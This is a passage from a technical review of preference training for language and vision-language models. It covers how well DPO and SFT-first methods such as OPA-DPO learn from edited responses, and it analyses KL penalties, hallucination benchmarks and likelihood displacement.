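A fixed threshold such as ε works badly for long responses. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model's own descriptions of images had an average perplexity of 1.171. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so that average was about 0.16 nats. At that rate, a 200-token description has a log-probability of about −32, which corresponds to a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. A threshold low enough to admit this description would also admit a two-token answer in which each token had a one-in-a-million probability.

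Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length but can hide a single unlikely word. The table shows invented figures for changes to a 200-token answer.

| Change | Tokens changed | Total log-probability | Mean per token | Rarest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −32.0 | −0.160 | 1 in 20 |
| One token with probability 0.6 gives way to one with 0.2 | 1 | −33.1 | −0.166 | 1 in 20 |
| The same token gives way to one with 1 in 22,000 | 1 | −41.5 | −0.207 | 1 in 22,000 |
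| Fluent paraphrase | 120 | −41.5 | −0.207 | 1 in 20 |

The second and third rows have the same edit distance but differ by more than 8 nats. The third and fourth have the same average, and the model is equally unlikely to produce either text word for word. But many similar wordings say the same thing as the paraphrase in the fourth row, and their combined probability may be high, whereas any answer that makes the correction in the third row has to include the rare word.

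Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, add a correction for how uncertain the model is at each position. Their score for the token $y_t$ is

$$\varphi_t = \log p_t(y_t) + H(p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token and *H* is its entropy, the average negative log-probability of a token drawn from it. If the model is choosing a character's name and gives 1,000 names equal chances, any one of them has a log-probability of −6.9, but the entropy is 6.9 and the score is zero. If the model gives "1859" a probability of 0.999 and "1869" the remaining 0.001, then "1869" also has a log-probability of −6.9, but the entropy is almost zero and the score stays near −6.9. The name is ordinary for this model and the date is not, although both are equally improbable.

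For text that the model samples itself, the score averages zero. For tokens from another source with distribution $q_t$, the average is $H(p_t) - H(q_t) - \mathrm{KL}(q_t\|p_t)$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give only the last term, which is exact only if both distributions have the same entropy. In their tests on several models, most tokens in outside text looked normal, because grammar leaves little choice, and a few outliers determined whether the whole text fitted the model. These outliers were mostly conjunctions and transitional words. If an editor corrects a fact and also adds a "moreover", both changes may therefore move the answer away from what the model would have written.

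Human editing can move an answer far from what the model would have written. In the onPanda study, three annotators worked on 21 image prompts. When they edited the model's answer by hand until it was good enough, its perplexity rose by 36%, to 1.596. For a 200-token answer, that is a drop of roughly 62 nats in log-probability. With the onPanda tool, an annotator changes only the first unsuitable token, either by choosing among the model's 20 most likely candidates or by typing a replacement, and the model then rewrites the rest. This raised perplexity by only 0.9%. Every word after the correction may differ from the original, so the edit distance can be large even when the text remains close to the model's distribution.

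In everyday use of the tool at the company StepFun, the model generated 97.0% of the tokens in accepted responses, and annotators picked 2.1% from the candidates and typed 0.9%. The study is small and includes no training experiment. Its perplexity measure is an average, so it can hide a single unlikely word. Perplexity varied by about 2.8% across the model's own samples, which is 5.5 nats over 200 tokens, so a typed word with a probability of 1 in 250 could go unnoticed.

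### What the KL penalty costs

The second step of the argument depends on a limit of zero probability, which a language model never reaches. Models turn a score $z_v$ for each token *v* into a probability with the softmax function, $e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$, which is positive for every finite score. Every response therefore has a positive probability under the reference model, and the divergence is finite.

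To see how large it gets, suppose the reference model gives a response probability *q* and the new policy raises this to *p*. The cheapest way to do so is to shrink all other responses in proportion, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Moving 10% of the probability onto a response with $q = e^{-50}$ adds about 4.7 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.47 units of reward at β = 0.1. This doesn't rule the response out, but since only one sample in ten would be this response, its reward must be about 4.7 higher than that of the others to offset the penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that much better would win 99% of comparisons.

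Even this overstates the penalty for learning from an edit, because the model only needs to give the right year, not reproduce one exact text. The same formula applies if *q* is the combined probability of all answers that give 1869. Raising that from 20% to 90% incurs a penalty of 1.1 nats, or 0.11 units of reward. If the reference model gives 1869 only once in 10,000 answers, the penalty is 8.0 nats, or 0.80 units. Making the right answer 2,000 times rarer raises the penalty only about sevenfold, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the rarity.

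The DPO loss doesn't contain the KL divergence either, and it keeps falling however far the edited response's probability rises above its value under the reference model. The parameter β controls how soon the loss flattens, but no term penalizes the rise.

A word can have a probability of exactly zero when a model generates text with a cut-off. Yang, Luo and colleagues sampled their original responses from only the 30 most likely tokens at each step, narrowed further to the smallest set that held 95% of the probability. A corrected word outside that cut-off can never appear. In their evaluations, they always chose the most likely token, so a correction had no visible effect until it became more likely than the word it replaced. This obstacle comes from decoding, and training can remove it by raising the corrected word's probability.

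### How fast the update weight fades

The third step holds up better, at least for large edits. The weight on a pair is

$$w = \sigma\big(-\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big)$$

Suppose an edited response contains ten tokens to which the reference model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 each. Training raises each to 1 in 1,000 and leaves the original response's probability unchanged. This adds 2.3 nats to each token's log-probability and 23 to the response's. At β = 0.1, DPO's gradient weight drops from 0.5 to 0.09 and the loss from 0.69 to 0.10. By DPO's measure, the model has nearly learned the pair, but each of the ten tokens is still very unlikely. Another tenfold rise would lower the weight to 0.01, while each token's probability would still be only 1 in 100.

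By contrast, raising the probability of one rare token from 1 in 10,000 to one half gains 8.5 nats and leaves the weight at 0.30. The weight depends on the total gain over the response, so a single token can become 5,000 times more likely without the weight falling by half.

Let *D* be the number of nats by which the original response's log-probability exceeds the edited response's under the reference model. By the same reasoning, when training has made the two equally likely, the gap in the DPO loss is exactly *D*, so the weight has fallen to $1/(1+e^{\beta D})$.

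| Edit | *D* (nats) | Weight when the edited response catches up (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One token with probability 0.6 gives way to one with 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.47 |
| One token with probability 0.6 gives way to one with 1 in 22,000 | 9.5 | 0.28 |
| Hand-editing of a 200-token answer, at the perplexities in the onPanda study | 62 | 0.002 |
| Ten tokens with probability 0.6 give way to ten with 1 in 10,000 | 87 | 0.0002 |

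A minimal edit therefore keeps most of its training signal until it becomes more likely than the original, even if the new word is rare, while a heavy revision loses nearly all of its signal long before that point. The signal fades later with a smaller β. At β = 0.01, the hand-edited answer would still have a weight of 0.35 when it became as likely as the original.

These figures assume that the original response's probability doesn't change. In practice it usually falls, which widens the gap and reduces the weight without making the edited response more likely. In the CLAIR experiment, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked log-probabilities on 100 held-out pairs for each dataset. Before training, GPT-4 Turbo's revisions were much less likely than Llama's originals. After training, the revisions had gained on the originals relative to the reference model, which is what the loss optimizes,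 but the originals were still more likely.

The same dataset produced the largest gain on that study's main test. A model can therefore improve a good deal while still assigning more probability to unedited answers than to edited ones. This weakens any argument based on the probability of the editor's exact text.

### What happened to the probabilities in training

Yang, Luo and colleagues checked their argument on 200 responses that GPT-4V had revised substantially. After plain DPO, the average log-probability per token of these revisions had hardly changed. When they fine-tuned the model on the edits before DPO, the average rose markedly.

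They also measured how much training had changed each model. At every position in the revised text, they computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. The table gives the mean over positions and the largest value in a response, both averaged over the 200 responses.

| Models compared | 7B, mean | 7B, largest | 13B, mean | 13B, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After plain DPO, against the base model | 0.039 | 0.396 | 0.044 | 0.421 |
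| After SFT only, against the base model | 0.276 | 1.839 | 0.174 | 1.364 |
| After SFT and then preference training, against the base model | 0.371 | 2.288 | 0.261 | 1.944 |
| After SFT and then preference training, against the model after SFT | 0.025 | 0.161 | 0.036 | 0.349 |

Yang, Luo and colleagues take the contrast between 0.039 and 0.371 as a sign that plain DPO can't close the gap to the revised responses. Another reading is possible given the last row. If DPO had been limited because the edits were unlikely, preference training should have moved the model further once SFT had made them likely. It moved the model slightly less, by 0.025 instead of 0.039 for the smaller model. Most of the total movement came from SFT, which directly raises the probability of its targets and had a starting learning rate 20 times that of the preference stage.

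The measurements also give little support to the idea that the weight fades. The gap between the two responses has to reach 23 nats before the weight falls to 0.09. If that gap had come from the revised responses becoming more likely, a 200-token response would have gained more than 0.1 nats per token. Their log-probabilities hardly changed, so either the weight stayed high or the original responses lost probability. A small learning rate, rather than off-policy data, could explain the result.

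A better test would sort edits by their initial log-probability and check whether the likelier ones gained more under identical training. The 200 heavily revised responses don't allow this test, and they are weak evidence about minimal edits. GPT-4V was instructed to keep as much of the original as possible, but was also allowed to replace whole sentences and add missing information.

Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, also say that corrected responses can depart from the policy's distribution. In their method, LLaVA-1.5-7B writes several descriptions of an image using a list of visible objects, and a judge picks a better and a worse one. DPO on these pairs cut the average hallucination score from 25.2 to 3.7. When a stronger model wrote the descriptions instead, the score fell only to between 11.2 and 16.0, depending on the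 model. This is good evidence that a model learns more from its own text than from text others write from scratch, but the comparison didn't include edited responses.

Their comparison of earlier methods includes some that train on edits without fine-tuning on them first. Of these, HSA-DPO reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-13B's responses with hallucinated objects from 44.6% to 5.0%, while HA-DPO reduced the 7B model's share only from 51.3% to 39.0%. The methods differ in their data and losses, so the comparison can't explain the difference in results. But the first result is hard to reconcile with the claim that DPO can never learn from expert corrections.

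### Choosing targets by the model's own probability

If closeness to the model helps, developers can generate several correct answers and train on the one most probable under the model. For SFT, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected solutions to coding, mathematics and logic problems from six models, discarded those with wrong answers, and kept the ones most probable under the model to be trained. Trained on these, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5% on coding and mathematics tests, compared with 38.8% when trained only on solutions from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest of the six. Training on three times as many randomly chosen solutions gave 31.7%.

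Later work found that the text a model finds most likely isn't always the most useful for training it. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained five models on long mathematical solutions from eleven others. For Qwen-2.5-7B, solutions from Magistral-Small were the most familiar in the group they highlight, at 0.55 nats per token, and led to a score of 47.6. Solutions from Qwen-3-8B, at 0.65 nats per token, led to 52.0, while those from GPT-OSS-20B, at 1.36, led to 42.7. Solutions can be too familiar to add much that is new to the model, or so unfamiliar that it has trouble learning from them.

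Yang, Lai and colleagues propose also looking at a token's rank, meaning its place when all tokens are sorted by probability. Their measure divides the average rank in a solution by the average negative log-probability, and lower is better. It favours tokens that are improbable but still among the model's leading candidates. Across the five models, it had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with scores after training. In the original Suez example, "1869" is the second choice with a probability of 0.2, so its ratio is 2/1.61, or 1.2. If it were the 500th choice with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the ratio would be 54. The measure was tested on complete solutions, not edits, but it matters for editors because it distinguishes corrections that are already among the model's alternatives from those that are new to it.

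For long answers, it matters which part of the text is scored. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) found that scores averaged over the whole response ranked long solutions from different models badly. It instead scores each step given only the prompt and the few steps before it, then averages over steps. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) score only the text just after the error. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 write five corrections for each failed solution and, among the correct ones, kept the one whose first eight sentences after the mistake had the highest average log-probability under the model being trained. Later sentences follow from a context that is already right, so they tend to be likely in every candidate and would dilute the score.

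With Llama-3.1-8B, this choice averaged 79.0% on five mathematics tests, compared with 77.3% for scoring the whole correction and 76.6% for picking a correct candidate at random. Windows of two and four sentences did no better than scoring everything, so the most local measure isn't the best either. These comparisons come from single training runs, and in the main experiment scores varied by about 0.4 points between runs.

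The kind of correction mattered much more than the scoring. Zhu and colleagues asked for a minimal fix only when the model usually solved the problem. When it kept giving the same wrong answer, they asked for several different ways to correct the error. When its wrong answers varied, they asked for a structured solution. Using the minimal-correction prompt for every problem lowered the average from 79.0% to 72.9%, which suggests that staying close to the original works poorly when the model's whole approach is wrong.

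The answer also has to be checked, because a high probability doesn't mean it is correct. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) compared log-probability with correctness and found that the strength and even the direction of the relationship depended on the dataset. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, models without post-training often showed a strong negative correlation. The correlation tended to be higher where the model was more accurate. Editors work on the questions that a model gets wrong, where its probabilities are least reliable. In the Suez example, a filter based on probability alone would select 1859.

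*TailSFT* (2026) does the opposite and concentrates training on responses that the model is still unlikely to produce. It compares the current loss on each response with the loss at the start and stops training on the responses whose loss has improved most. The reasoning is that making a response more likely helps little if repeated sampling already produces it. The two approaches are easier to reconcile for edits than for complete answers, because a good minimal edit keeps most of the text likely under the model and puts unlikely tokens where the model needs to change.

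*Edit, Don't Imitate* (Ye, Deng et al., 2026) avoids the distance problem by never producing the edited text. A vision-language model answers a geometry question, and if the answer is wrong, a teacher model receives it along with a correct solution and an instruction to fix the answer with the smallest possible edits. The teacher only assigns a probability to each token of the wrong answer, and training lowers the probability of tokens that are less likely under the teacher than under the model itself. About 2% of the tokens in wrong answers meet this condition. In one 515-token answer, a teacher that saw a description of the diagram but had no instruction to edit marked 224 tokens, many of them in correct passages. With the instruction, the teacher singled out the phrase in which the model had misidentified the hypotenuse.

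## Does fine-tuning on the edits first make preference training work?

Another way to deal with unlikely edits is to make them more likely before preference training. Yang, Luo and colleagues do this in On-Policy Alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), which fine-tunes the model on the edited answers and then runs preference training on the tuned model. They apply it to hallucinations in image descriptions, meaning claims about things that aren't in the picture. On LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, the two stages together did much better than either alone. But the first stage also brought a large gain alone, so it is less clear that it makes the second more effective.

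### How OPA-DPO works

The method uses 4,800 images and prompts from the dataset of RLAIF-V, an earlier method for reducing hallucinations. LLaVA-1.5 answers each prompt. GPT-4V then receives the image, the prompt, LLaVA's answer and a second answer that serves as an approximate ideal. It scores each of LLaVA's sentences from 1 (entirely wrong) to 4 (fully accurate) and labels errors as visual or linguistic. It then rewrites the faulty sentences with as few changes as possible.

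The second answer, which Yang, Luo and colleagues call the ground truth, is the preferred response from the RLAIF-V dataset. It is a model's answer that scored better than another, not a reference written by a human.

Next comes SFT on both the edited answers and the ground-truth answers, using low-rank adapters (LoRA). This technique freezes each weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose scaled product is added to it:

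$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank *r*, which is the width of the thin matrices, is 256, and α is 512. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, training adjusts 2.1 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. The SFT stage makes two passes through the data.

In the last step, the tuned model becomes both the starting point and the reference model for four passes of preference training. Write *m* for the image, *m′* for a copy with 30% of its pixels masked, and $y_o$, $y_e$ and $y_g$ for the original, edited and ground-truth answers. If Δ is now the change in log-probability since the end of SFT, the loss for one prompt, leaving out some sentence weights, is

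$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{y \in \{y_e,\, y_g\}} \Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y,m)-\Delta(y_o,m)]\big) + 0.2\,\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y,m)-\Delta(y,m')]\big) + \log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y,m)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary DPO, with the original answer as the rejected one. The second keeps the text the same but damages the image, training the model to give the good answer a higher probability with the intact image than with the damaged one. The third is an anchor that rewards a rise in the good answer's own probability.

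The sentence weights are supposed to concentrate training on errors and their corrections, but the published table does the reverse, assigning a weight of 2.5 to sentences that GPT-4V scored as fully accurate and 1.0 to those it scored as entirely wrong. The weights had little effect on the main test.

### What a new reference model changes

Yang, Luo and colleagues define on-policy relative to the reference model, so replacing that model can turn the same edit from off-policy into on-policy. Let *S*(*y*) be the number of nats that SFT adds to a response's log-probability. With the tuned model as the reference, the best policy for a reward *r* satisfies

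$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + S(y) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

The KL penalty now covers only movement after SFT, so the first *S*(*y*) nats are not penalized. The hand-edited answer in the earlier example was 62 nats less likely than the original. At β = 0.1, its reward has to be 6.2 higher for the two to become equally likely. If SFT closes 40 of the 62 nats, the reward has to be only 2.2 higher, and the DPO weight at the point where the two are equally likely rises from 0.002 to 0.10.

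Changing only the starting point would have a very different effect. With the base model still as the reference, the pair in this example would begin preference training with a gap of 40 nats and a weight of only 0.018, as if it were already nearly learned. OPA-DPO changes both the starting point and the reference, and its experiments don't separate their effects.

With the new reference, the loss no longer keeps the model near the original LLaVA. Any errors or habits that SFT introduces become part of the reference, so the KL penalty discourages preference training from removing them.

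### The results on LLaVA-1.5

The main test is AMBER, in which the model describes 1,004 images with annotated objects. The hallucination rate is the share of descriptions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image, and the coverage is the share of annotated objects that the descriptions mention. Object HalBench measures a similar hallucination rate on 300 images. All figures are percentages.

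| Training | AMBER rate, 7B | AMBER coverage, 7B | AMBER rate, 13B | Object HalBench rate, 7B | Object HalBench rate, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 55.7 | 51.0 |
| SFT only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| Preference training only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 23.0 | 32.7 |
| Both | 11.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 16.3 |

Adding SFT before preference training roughly halves the final hallucination rate. If SFT made preference training work, preference training should lower the rate more after SFT than without it, but for the 7B model it did not do so on either AMBER or Object HalBench. On AMBER, preference training lowered the rate by 12.1 points without SFT and by 11.6 points after it, so the gains from the two steps roughly add up. On Object HalBench, it lowered the rate by 32.7 points without SFT and by 15.0 points after it.

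The 13B model's results support the theory more strongly. On AMBER, preference training lowered its rate by 4.3 points without SFT and by 8.6 points after it. The theory also looks stronger when the cuts are measured as percentages, because the rates are already lower after SFT. With SFT first, the cut on AMBER grows from 35% to 50% for the 7B model and from 14% to 40% for the 13B model. On Object HalBench, it grows from 36% to 48% for the 13B model but shrinks from 59% to 54% for the 7B model. Preference training on these data clearly works without SFT, and how much SFT strengthens it depends on the model and the test.

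The paper's headline figure is a 13.26% further reduction on AMBER compared with the best earlier method, RLAIF-V. RLAIF-V's rate is 16.2% and OPA-DPO's is 11.6%, and the paper divides that 4.6-point difference by the base model's rate of 34.7%. Relative to RLAIF-V's own rate, the reduction is 28%. The 5.39% reported for Object HalBench comes from the same calculation, with rates of 16.0% and 13.0%. That benchmark has 300 images, so each rate has a standard error of about 2 points, and the 3-point lead could easily be chance.

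### What else contributed

The extra terms in the loss account for the lead over RLAIF-V on AMBER. When Yang, Luo and colleagues removed both the image term and the anchor but kept the SFT step, the 7B model's rate rose from 11.6% to 16.2%, the same as RLAIF-V's. The model also began to repeat its last words or sentence without ending the answer, in 15.1% of descriptions compared with 0.6% under the full loss. This repetition occurred in 15.7% of descriptions when they removed only the image term and 6.7% when they removed only the anchor.

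Too much weight on the image term causes the same fault. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 1.0 cut the hallucination rate to 9.3%, the lowest in the study, but 20.8% of descriptions fell into repetition and coverage dropped to 43.5%. A model can therefore reach a low hallucination rate while becoming much worse at describing pictures.

Even with the recommended settings, coverage fell from 51.6% to 47.9%. The preference stage causes this loss, since SFT alone raised coverage slightly while cutting the hallucination rate by a third. In one example, the base model describes three people walking through a field and wrongly gives each a backpack. The fully trained model leaves out the backpacks, but also the trees, which are in the picture. Mentioning fewer objects can't easily explain the whole gain, because the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated also fell, from 7.7% to 2.2%. But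 it does make the descriptions look better than they are when judged by hallucination rate. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, the 7B model's score barely changed, from 83.0 to 83.2.

Yang, Luo and colleagues didn't test SFT on the edits alone, so it is unknown how much the edits contributed. Half of the SFT targets were ground-truth answers, which also appeared as winners in preference training, and GPT-4V could consult them while editing. The count of 4,800 training examples also leaves out the sampling and scoring used to produce the RLAIF-V answers. More data helped mainly in the second stage. The SFT-only model hardly improved as the dataset grew, whereas doubling the dataset from 2,400 to 4,800 examples lowered the final 7B model's rate from 15.1% to 11.6%.

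### Edits without the SFT step

If the SFT step were essential, methods that run preference training directly on corrected answers should do badly. One of them, HA-DPO, did. This 2023 method uses GPT-4 to correct a model's descriptions, and it left LLaVA-1.5-7B at 35.6% on AMBER, slightly worse than no training.

HSA-DPO does far better with no SFT step. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and GPT-4V annotate hallucinations sentence by sentence, then trained an open model to detect them. For each faulty description, the detector lists the errors, each with a reason and a severity from 1 to 3, and LLaVA-1.5-13B uses the list to rewrite the description. Preference training on the original and rewritten descriptions brought the 13B model to 13.4% on AMBER. The difference from OPA-DPO's 12.8% is within the margin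 of error. Coverage was also similar, at 47.3% for HSA-DPO and 48.3% for OPA-DPO.

Yang, Luo and colleagues class HSA-DPO's corrections as off-policy, but the rewriter appears to be the model being trained. Its rewrites should therefore be fairly likely under that model, even though an outside detector supplies the list of errors to fix. This makes HSA-DPO a weaker counterexample to the distance argument than it first seems. The detector was still essential. When LLaVA rewrote its descriptions without the list of errors, the trained model's rate was 32.4%.

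The loss in HSA-DPO may also do some of the work of SFT. It multiplies the loser's term by the average severity *s* of the errors across all sentences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HSA}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_e) - s\,\Delta(y_o)]\big)$$

A five-sentence description with one error of severity 3 has *s* = 0.6. The words before the edit cancel in plain DPO, but here they enter the gap with a weight of 0.4, so training raises the probability of the text that both versions share. But plain DPO on the same pairs already reached 15.5%, so most of the improvement came from the data.

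### Using only the model's own samples

The main alternative uses no edits. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the model answer each prompt several times with the same settings, so that the answers share a style and differ mostly in content. A language model splits each answer into separate claims and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the clock reads 11:20. A second vision-language model answers the questions from the image. Of two answers, the one with fewer claims that this model rates as more likely false than true becomes the preferred answer. The procedure runs for four rounds of 4,000 prompts, each using new answers from the latest model.

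This works even without a stronger judge. When OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, checked its own claims, its hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 19.4% to 4.5%.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues also compared their pairs with human corrections. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on three sets of pairs, all using the prompts from *RLHF-V*. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 28.5% with the original human-corrected pairs, 10.1% with pairs of LLaVA's own samples, and 25.7% when the human-corrected answers replaced the winners in the own-sample pairs. The human corrections did much worse, but the annotators had mostly corrected the output of other models, so LLaVA was learning from corrections of mistakes it might never make, in wording that wasn't its own. For a fair test of editing, the annotators would have needed to correct LLaVA's own answers.

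Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*. They sampled five answers to each prompt and used a classifier with access to a reference answer to estimate the probability that each one contained a hallucination. The answer with the lowest probability became the winner, and the one with the highest became the loser. Training on these pairs gave a hallucination rate of 13.7% on Object HalBench, compared with 24.3% when reference answers from existing datasets replaced the winners. More than half of the prompts came from *RLHF-V*, so many of the reference answers were probably the same human corrections, made mostly to other models' output. This comparison therefore doesn't test edits to LLaVA's own answers either. The method also begins with a round of training that prefers the reference answers, partly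 to make the model's responses longer, so it isn't purely on-policy and it too moves the model towards outside text first.

They support their case with a proof about a single training step on an outside answer. The proof shows that if the model's first choice is a hallucinated word, that word stays ahead of every correct word except the one in the training text. With an edited answer, the correct word is the one in the training text, so the proof doesn't apply. It also covers only the push towards the target, not the push away from the original answer.

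Yu, Xu and colleagues report results for both approaches on LLaVA-1.5-7B. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions about images, and GPT-4 judges the answers. Their figures for OPA-DPO differ slightly from those in the OPA-DPO paper.

| Method | Source of the winner | AMBER rate | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench rate | MMHal-Bench rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.0 | 61 |
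| HA-DPO | Edits | 35.6 | 52.1 | 53.3 | 65 |
| OPA-DPO | Edits and ground-truth answers, after SFT | 11.4 | 45.5 | 14.0 | 45 |
| RLAIF-V | Own samples | 16.2 | 50.4 | 14.7 | 38 |
| Yu, Xu and colleagues | Own samples, after a round on reference answers | 13.6 | 48.6 | 12.3 | 30 |

Among the three successful methods, those with lower hallucination rates on AMBER also have lower coverage, so their ranking there partly reflects how cautious each model has become. Both own-sample methods beat OPA-DPO on MMHal-Bench, but the benchmark has only 96 questions, so each figure has a standard error of about 5 points. Neither approach is clearly better overall, and the methods also differ in their prompts, losses and amounts of data.

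Better judging can't help when none of a model's own samples is right. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, at least one of *n* samples is right with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Five samples include the right answer 67% of the time when *p* is 0.2, but only 0.05% of the time when *p* is 1 in 10,000. Yu, Xu and colleagues discard every prompt for which all five answers contain hallucinations, though an editor could help most on prompts where the model always fails. They also discard the prompts for which no answer contains hallucinations, and the two groups together make up nearly half of the total.

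### Newer models

Later work improves the samples themselves. Nam and Jeong have the model caption a picture several times, generate new images from the captions, and list the objects that recur when a judge compares these images with the original. The model then describes the picture with that list as a hint. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, they measured an AMBER rate of 9.6% for this method and 13.7% for OPA-DPO, but they didn't report coverage. Removing the hint raised the average hallucination score across AMBER and Object HalBench from 3.7 to 7.1. The gains are much smaller on models that hallucinate less to begin with. The method cut this average by 85% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but by only 14% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 9.5 to 8.2.

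In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with OPA-DPO. They scored descriptions by the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of mentioned objects that are really in the image, so a model can't score well by saying little. On AMBER, the untrained model scored 76.5, plain DPO 77.7 and OPA-DPO 67.8. The untrained model mentioned 64.0% of the objects present, and 4.9% of the objects it mentioned were hallucinated. Unless OPA-DPO made hallucinations more frequent, its score implies coverage of only 51% to 53%, so the caution seen in LLaVA did much more harm in Qwen.

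OPA-DPO answered 85.4% of AMBER's yes-or-no questions about images correctly, compared with 83.9% for the untrained model and 71.8% for plain DPO. Training on a model's own samples doesn't prevent excessive caution either. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards each sampled answer as a whole, scored 69.9 on the descriptions. Long and colleagues' method, which rewards or penalises each short stretch of text separately and uses much fuller object labels, raised the score to 82.8 and coverage to 73.2%.

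These results don't settle whether SFT should come first. Plain DPO lacks OPA-DPO's image and anchor terms as well as its SFT step, so any of these differences could have caused the loss of coverage. Microsoft Research's blog post *OPA-DPO* reports that extending the method to another model, LLaVA-OneVision, cut the hallucination rate by 43.2% with 2,400 examples. That result doesn't isolate the effect of SFT either, because it compares against the model before OPA-DPO training.

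For text-only models, the nearest evidence is the CLAIR experiment, in which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran SFT and preference training separately on the same revisions, never one after the other. Reproducing the SFT-first effect would require all four conditions in the LLaVA-1.5 table, and none of these later experiments includes all four.

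## Why can preference training make the edited answer less likely?

SFT before preference training makes an edited answer more likely, but preference training can then make it less likely again even as the loss improves. This is called likelihood displacement, and several groups of researchers have blamed it on pairs whose answers are too similar. Minimal edits produce such pairs, since they isolate a fault by keeping the two answers nearly identical. If the researchers are right, the pairs that isolate a fault most precisely are also the most likely to cause displacement.

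### What the loss leaves open

The effect is easy to see when training is very long. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) records average log-probabilities, in nats, while DPO trains the small model GPT-2 Medium on 100 preference pairs.

| Passes through the data | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
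| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap between the preferred and rejected responses grew elevenfold, while the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 61 nats. Developers normally stop after a few passes through the data, but the same pattern appears in much shorter runs.

A single training step shows when the preferred response falls. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. DPO moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$. For a small step on one pair, and leaving out a positive factor common to both expressions,

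$$\text{change in } \log \pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \text{change in the gap} \propto \|g_w - g_l\|^2$$

The gap can only grow, but the preferred response loses probability whenever the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$.

If two responses have nothing in common, their gradients are at right angles. If both gradients have length 10, the preferred response's log-probability changes by 100 and the gap by 200, so the preferred response gains half a nat for every nat the gap widens. Now suppose the responses are nearly identical and their gradients point the same way. If the preferred response's gradient has length 10 and the rejected one's has length 11, the changes are −10 and 1, so the preferred response loses 10 nats for every nat the gap widens. If the rejected one's gradient has length 9, the preferred response gains 10 nats. With near-identical pairs, a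 slight difference between the gradients can therefore greatly raise or lower both probabilities.

The preferred response can become less probable only if the rejected one has the longer gradient. Gradients tend to be longer for improbable text, and training makes the rejected response improbable, so the preferred response's probability can fall more easily as training goes on. This would fit what D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw when they tested DPO on held-out pairs, including revised ones. The log-probabilities of both responses were relatively high in the first steps and low later on. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in vision-language models, where the preferred response's probability rises briefly and then declines steadily.

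Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss permits such a fall even in theory. The loss can also be derived from a weaker objective that penalizes departures from the reference model only on responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it, the best policy under this objective gives every response in the dataset at most 1/*e*, or about 37%, of its reference probability. Edited answers will nearly always meet this condition, because a good paraphrase of an edited answer deserves the same reward. The proof doesn't show that training reaches this solution.

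Pipano and colleagues propose a loss that replaces each log-probability change Δ with $\Delta e^{-\Delta}$, so a fall of one nat counts 2.7 times as much and a fall of three nats 20 times as much. They report less displacement than with DPO and competitive benchmark scores. The changes still cancel if both answers' log-probabilities fall by the same amount.

### How "Yes" can gain when "No" beats "Never"

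*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) traces displacement to the way a model represents words. Before choosing a token, the model computes a vector called the hidden state. It scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the hidden state and that token's output vector. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

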